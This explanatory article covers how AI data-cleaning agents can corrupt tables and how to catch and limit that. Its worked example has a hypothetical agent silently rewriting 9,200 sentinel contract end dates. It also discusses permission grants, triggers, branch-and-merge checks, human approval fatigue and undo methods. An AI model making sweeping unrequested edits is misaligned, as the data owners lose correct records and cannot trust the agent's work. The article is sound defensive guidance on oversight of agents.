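Most automatic checks test whether data is valid, which the UK government's *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021) defines as having the expected format, type and range. A valid value can still be wrong. In the article's example, "blue" is a valid eye colour but incorrect for someone with brown eyes.

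Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a company has 10,000 contracts, all of which have already started. The end date is 9999-12-31 for 9,200 of them, in the past for 780, and within the next three weeks for 20. That day, a cleaning agent assumes 9999 is a mistyped year and changes every 9999-12-31 to 2026-12-31.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| End dates that are valid dates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
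| End dates later than the start date | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| End dates between 2000 and 2100 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Contracts in force on 5 December 2026 | 9,220 | 9,220 |
| End dates of 9999-12-31 | 9,200 | 0 |
| End dates identical to the original | 10,000 | 800 |
| Contracts ending in the next 30 days | 20 | 9,220 |
| Contracts in force on 1 January 2027 | 9,200 | 0 |

The first three checks find nothing wrong. The range check even makes the damage look like an improvement, because the column's score rises from 8 to 100 per cent. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), also from the UK government, recommends some tolerance in such rules. An animal's birth date should normally fall within the last 50 years, but a tortoise born in 1900 doesn't make the data unfit for use, so the target might be 98 per cent. That target allows for rare exceptions, but not for a convention that covers 92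 per cent of the rows.

### Comparing the table with its original

The nightly count that helps keep a declaration up to date also catches this edit. No contract ends while an agent cleans a copy of the table, so the count of 9999-12-31 should stay at 9,200. A single copying mistake, such as 9999-12-13, would lower it to 9,199. Comparing the ids of the rows that hold the value is safer, because the count would miss a swap in which one contract loses the sentinel and another wrongly gains it.

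A program can do something similar without a declaration by recording the most common values in each column and reporting any that disappear. This would catch the loss of 9999-12-31 but would miss an edit to a single test account.

A cell-by-cell comparison finds both. It matches the old and new rows by id and lists every difference. Nobody will read 9,200 differences one at a time, but a query can group them by old and new value:

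```sql
SELECT o.contract_end AS old_value,
       n.contract_end AS new_value,
       COUNT(*) AS changed
FROM contract_before AS o
JOIN contract_after AS n ON n.id = o.id
WHERE o.contract_end IS DISTINCT FROM n.contract_end
GROUP BY o.contract_end, n.contract_end;
```

The query returns one row: 9999-12-31, 2026-12-31, 9200. The condition IS DISTINCT FROM also finds changes to and from null. If the agent had replaced the sentinel with null, a query using the ordinary "not equal" would have reported no changes.

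This query also leaves out any rows that the agent deleted. The *Table Diff Guide* for SQLMesh, a program for building warehouse tables, describes a comparison tool that avoids this by keeping unmatched rows from both tables and counting them separately. The tool also reports the share of unchanged values in each column. For the contract table, it would report that the columns match and that 8 per cent of the end dates are unchanged.

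Rerunning downstream queries shows which differences matter to the business, but the result depends on which queries are rerun. The number of contracts in force today is the same before and after the edit, and would stay correct until 30 December, but the report on contracts about to end is wrong immediately. A team should therefore rerun queries about past, present and future dates. Good repairs also change results, so someone has to explain each difference, which is easier if the agent applies one rule at a time.

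### Limits set before the edit

*The Government Data Quality Framework* says that correcting data directly is risky and advises organisations to try other remedies first, such as better checks at data entry. An agent that only has to find errors can have read-only access to the data and write its proposed changes to a separate table.

An agent that has to make corrections rarely needs access to every column. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can let it read the whole customer table but change only names and cities:

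```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customer TO cleaning_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (name, city) ON customer TO cleaning_agent;
```

With only these permissions, the agent cannot alter an end date or delete a test account, but it could still rename the account. Permissions for whole columns also do not help when a column holds both sentinels and errors. For such a column, a team can use a trigger, a small program that the database runs at each update. A trigger can compare the old value with the new one and block any change to a declared sentinel. It needs an exception for the billing program, which has to replace 9999-12-31 when a contract ends.

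SQL Server's temporal tables have built-in limits on what an agent may change. According to Microsoft's *Temporal table considerations and limitations*, the database blocks writes to the start and end columns, direct changes to the history table, and, while versioning is on, TRUNCATE commands on the main table. An agent with permission to delete rows can still do equivalent harm, because deleting a current row moves it to the history table and sets its end date to the time of deletion. The agent's account should also lack permission to switch versioning off.

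Ledger tables, another SQL Server feature, are stricter. Microsoft does not support deleting old data from their history, and a ledger table cannot be converted back into an ordinary table. This suits an audit record, but it means that mistakes stay in the history along with correct values.

**Working copies.** An agent can also edit a copy, often called a branch, which replaces the live data only after a check. In *GitLake*, a branch shares all unchanged files with the original, so creating one nearly always takes about 80 milliseconds or less. Once the agent finishes, a person inspects the branch and approves the merge.

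*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) adds an automatic test before the merge. An ordinary function examines the branch and returns true or false, and the merge goes ahead only if the result is true. In a related design in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), an engineer writes the test and still reviews the branch after it passes. Comparing declared values would be a good test of this kind because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

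Branches do not fully isolate an agent's changes. GitLake's developers used a formal model of their system to find a case in which a job fails halfway and leaves its branch open, a second agent starts from that branch, and the half-finished data reaches the live tables. The second agent could in this way spread end dates that the failed job had altered.

Testing an agent's changes on separate branches can also be slow. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested databases on tasks that include data cleaning, where agents try several repairs on separate branches and compare the results. No system could run all the tasks at scale. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, while Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Newer designs do better. In *Git4Data* (2026), the same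 benchmark's cleaning task became at most 3.2 times slower when the amount of data grew tenfold.

### How TabClean builds a cleaning program

TabClean, Wang and colleagues' system, limits edits through guards, which are conditions a value must meet before a rule may change it. Its process has eight stages.

1. A sampling program chooses between 110 and 369 rows, depending on the table, and people supply the correct values.
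2. Another program summarises the columns of this sample.
3. A model diagnoses the errors and grades the evidence for each repair. The evidence is strongest when the right value follows mechanically, as with a date in the wrong format. It is also good enough when other rows supply the answer, for example when nearly every row for a city gives the same state.
4. A second model plans the repairs and gives each one a column, a condition and a place in the order.
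5. A third model writes the plan as Python code. The code must read all values as text, keep every row in place, and contain no list of particular rows or answers.
6. The code runs on the labelled rows. If it crashes, a model may fix the fault but not change the cleaning plan.
7. An ordinary program compares the output with the labels and keeps the best version so far. A reviewing model then marks each rule to keep, change or remove, and the process returns to the fourth stage.
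8. The best version runs on the whole table without a model.

If *f* is a repair and *x* the value in the cell, the guard makes the new value

*f*(*x*) if *dirty*(*x*) ∧ *not yet clean*(*x*) ∧ *evidence* ∧ *in scope*(*x*), and *x* otherwise.

After a round in which a rule damaged correct cells, the models can add a further guard against that mistake.

Wang and colleagues compared TabClean with four other cleaning systems. The table gives F1 scores on rows outside the labelled sample.

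| Benchmark table | Labelled rows | TabClean | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 150 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Flights | 110 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Beers | 240 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Taxes | 150 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Rayyan | 150 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Films | 369 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The Rayyan result deserves little weight because a cleaner can score points on that table by reproducing the scrambled dates that *Cleaning or Recalling?* found in the reference data. TabClean does not use outside knowledge, so it cannot repair many of the addresses and identifiers in the hospital table.

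Wang and colleagues count a false positive only when a program changes a cell that was already right. A wrong new value in a cell that was already wrong lowers recall instead. The near-perfect precision therefore means that the programs hardly ever changed correct cells. This is the right thing to measure for sentinels, as long as the reference table retains them.

Labelling rows for TabClean takes one to two hours per table, compared with two to ten minutes for the two rival systems that use labelled rows. With fewer labelled rows, TabClean mostly missed more errors. At ten rows, its F1 on the hospital table fell to 0.13, but its precision across the tables stayed high. On large tables, TabClean's shorter running time makes up for the extra labelling. It ran for 4.42 minutes on the tax table, while the closest rival, Baran, ran for 89.8 hours.

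### One rule and every matching row

A data owner can read a cleaning program before it runs, but has no such code to check when a model edits cells one by one. In the contract table, a few lines of code would make all 9,200 changes. But if a rule in the program is wrong, it alters every matching row, and does so again each time the company reuses the program on a new batch.

One rule in TabClean's program for the tax table, for example, removes leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 becomes 627. Real American ZIP codes can begin with zero, and 00627 is in Puerto Rico. The program removes the zeros because the reference table has none, and by the benchmark's count it made 118,150 correct repairs in total and no false ones. Its guards worked as designed and restricted the rule to cells made up entirely of digits, but they could not detect that the reference values were wrong.

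The rule for stripping leading zeros skips any cell that would be left empty, so it would protect the common placeholder ZIP code 00000 by accident. If a company later used 00001 for customers with no fixed address, the same program would change it to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a column's meaning can change over time, and call for stronger checks before anyone reuses a program.

The damage from a wrong rule follows a regular pattern, so it can sometimes be reversed. For example, if a rule strips the leading zeros from five-digit ZIP codes, a program can put them back.

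When a sentinel is common, the way it is labelled also has a large effect on the test results. A random sample of 150 contracts would contain about 138 with the date 9999-12-31. A program that changes this date will fail badly if the person labelling the sample knows the convention, but if that person "corrects" all 138, the sample will strongly support making the same change in the other rows.

### Small changes that a person can review

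In *Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs*, a workshop paper for the VLDB database conference, Van Renen, Rengert and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents much narrower tasks. They point out that many cleaning decisions depend on knowledge of the field, so a person would have to make them even if agents worked perfectly.

In the Dataloom system, an agent writes SQL for one column and tests it. The user then receives the code, an explanation, and a sample of values before and after the change, including some that stay the same. The code runs on the full table only if the user approves it.

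Van Renen and colleagues use as an example a table from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which some numbers have letters attached, as in "1.34531 b" and "1.25080 ep". They list these suffixes among the problems to fix, but in Eurostat's notation *b* marks a break in the series, *e* an estimate and *p* a provisional figure. A before-and-after sample that showed 1.34531 without the *b* would look like a clear improvement, and a user who didn't know the notation would probably approve it. Moving the letters to a second column would keep both the number and the warning. They did not measure how many bad rules their users catch.

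Related work suggests that approval is a weak safeguard if people have to give it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

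Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. The check screens for destructive or irreversible commands, so it might well allow an update to end dates, which can look like what the user asked for.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. This difference is a reason to have people review a complete cleaning rule once, with a count of the rows it affects, rather than approve a long series of small changes, though it may only mean that plans give people more to disagree with.

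Generated code takes less time to write, but not necessarily less time to check. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports that, among 20 people who knew SQL, having a model write the queries cut the time per query by 31 per cent. Accuracy did not improve and may have fallen, though the group was too small to tell. GitLake's developers expect human review to become the bottleneck as agents produce more branches than people can inspect.

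### Undoing an edit

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring data exactly. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, whoever restores it must have permission to write it back, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the changed data.

Even when all three hold, restoring a backup can destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four text files, had a second writer edit them afterward, and then restored the saved originals. This erased the second writer's changes every time. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits affected the same line, the merging program left the decision to a person.

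For databases, they tested a reverse update that changes a row only if it still holds the agent's value. Applied to the contracts, with a log of every changed cell, it could look like this in PostgreSQL:

```sql
UPDATE contract AS c
SET contract_end = l.old_value
FROM cleaning_log AS l
WHERE c.id = l.id
  AND c.contract_end IS NOT DISTINCT FROM l.new_value;
```

If a customer cancelled after the cleaning and staff entered 20 December, the last condition stops the reverse update from changing that date. In Waghmare and Sufi's small SQLite tests, the reverse update also preserved later changes, both to other rows and to the same row. But it would still wrongly reopen a contract if the customer cancelled from 31 December and the clerk, finding that date already in the record, changed nothing.

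A temporal table keeps a history that can supply the earlier state, and IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes scripts that write an "undo file" as they run. The same article mentions a cleaning company whose agent puts new records in a temporary store, where an employee can catch a mistake before it overwrites a good record. Rollback mechanisms are rare in research on long-running agents, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works.

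None of this undoes what other systems have already done. If the mailing program runs the night after the cleaning, 9,220 customers receive a letter saying their contract ends this month, and 9,200 of the letters are wrong. Restoring the dates corrects the table, but the company still has to write to those 9,200 customers again, and some may have signed with a competitor. Similarly, reversing a bank transfer usually requires a second transfer.

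The company can reduce this risk by not running the mailing and billing programs until the table has passed the comparison with the original. Logging which programs read the table, and when, also helps. If someone discovers the mistake a week later, they can use the log to find which letters and invoices need correcting.
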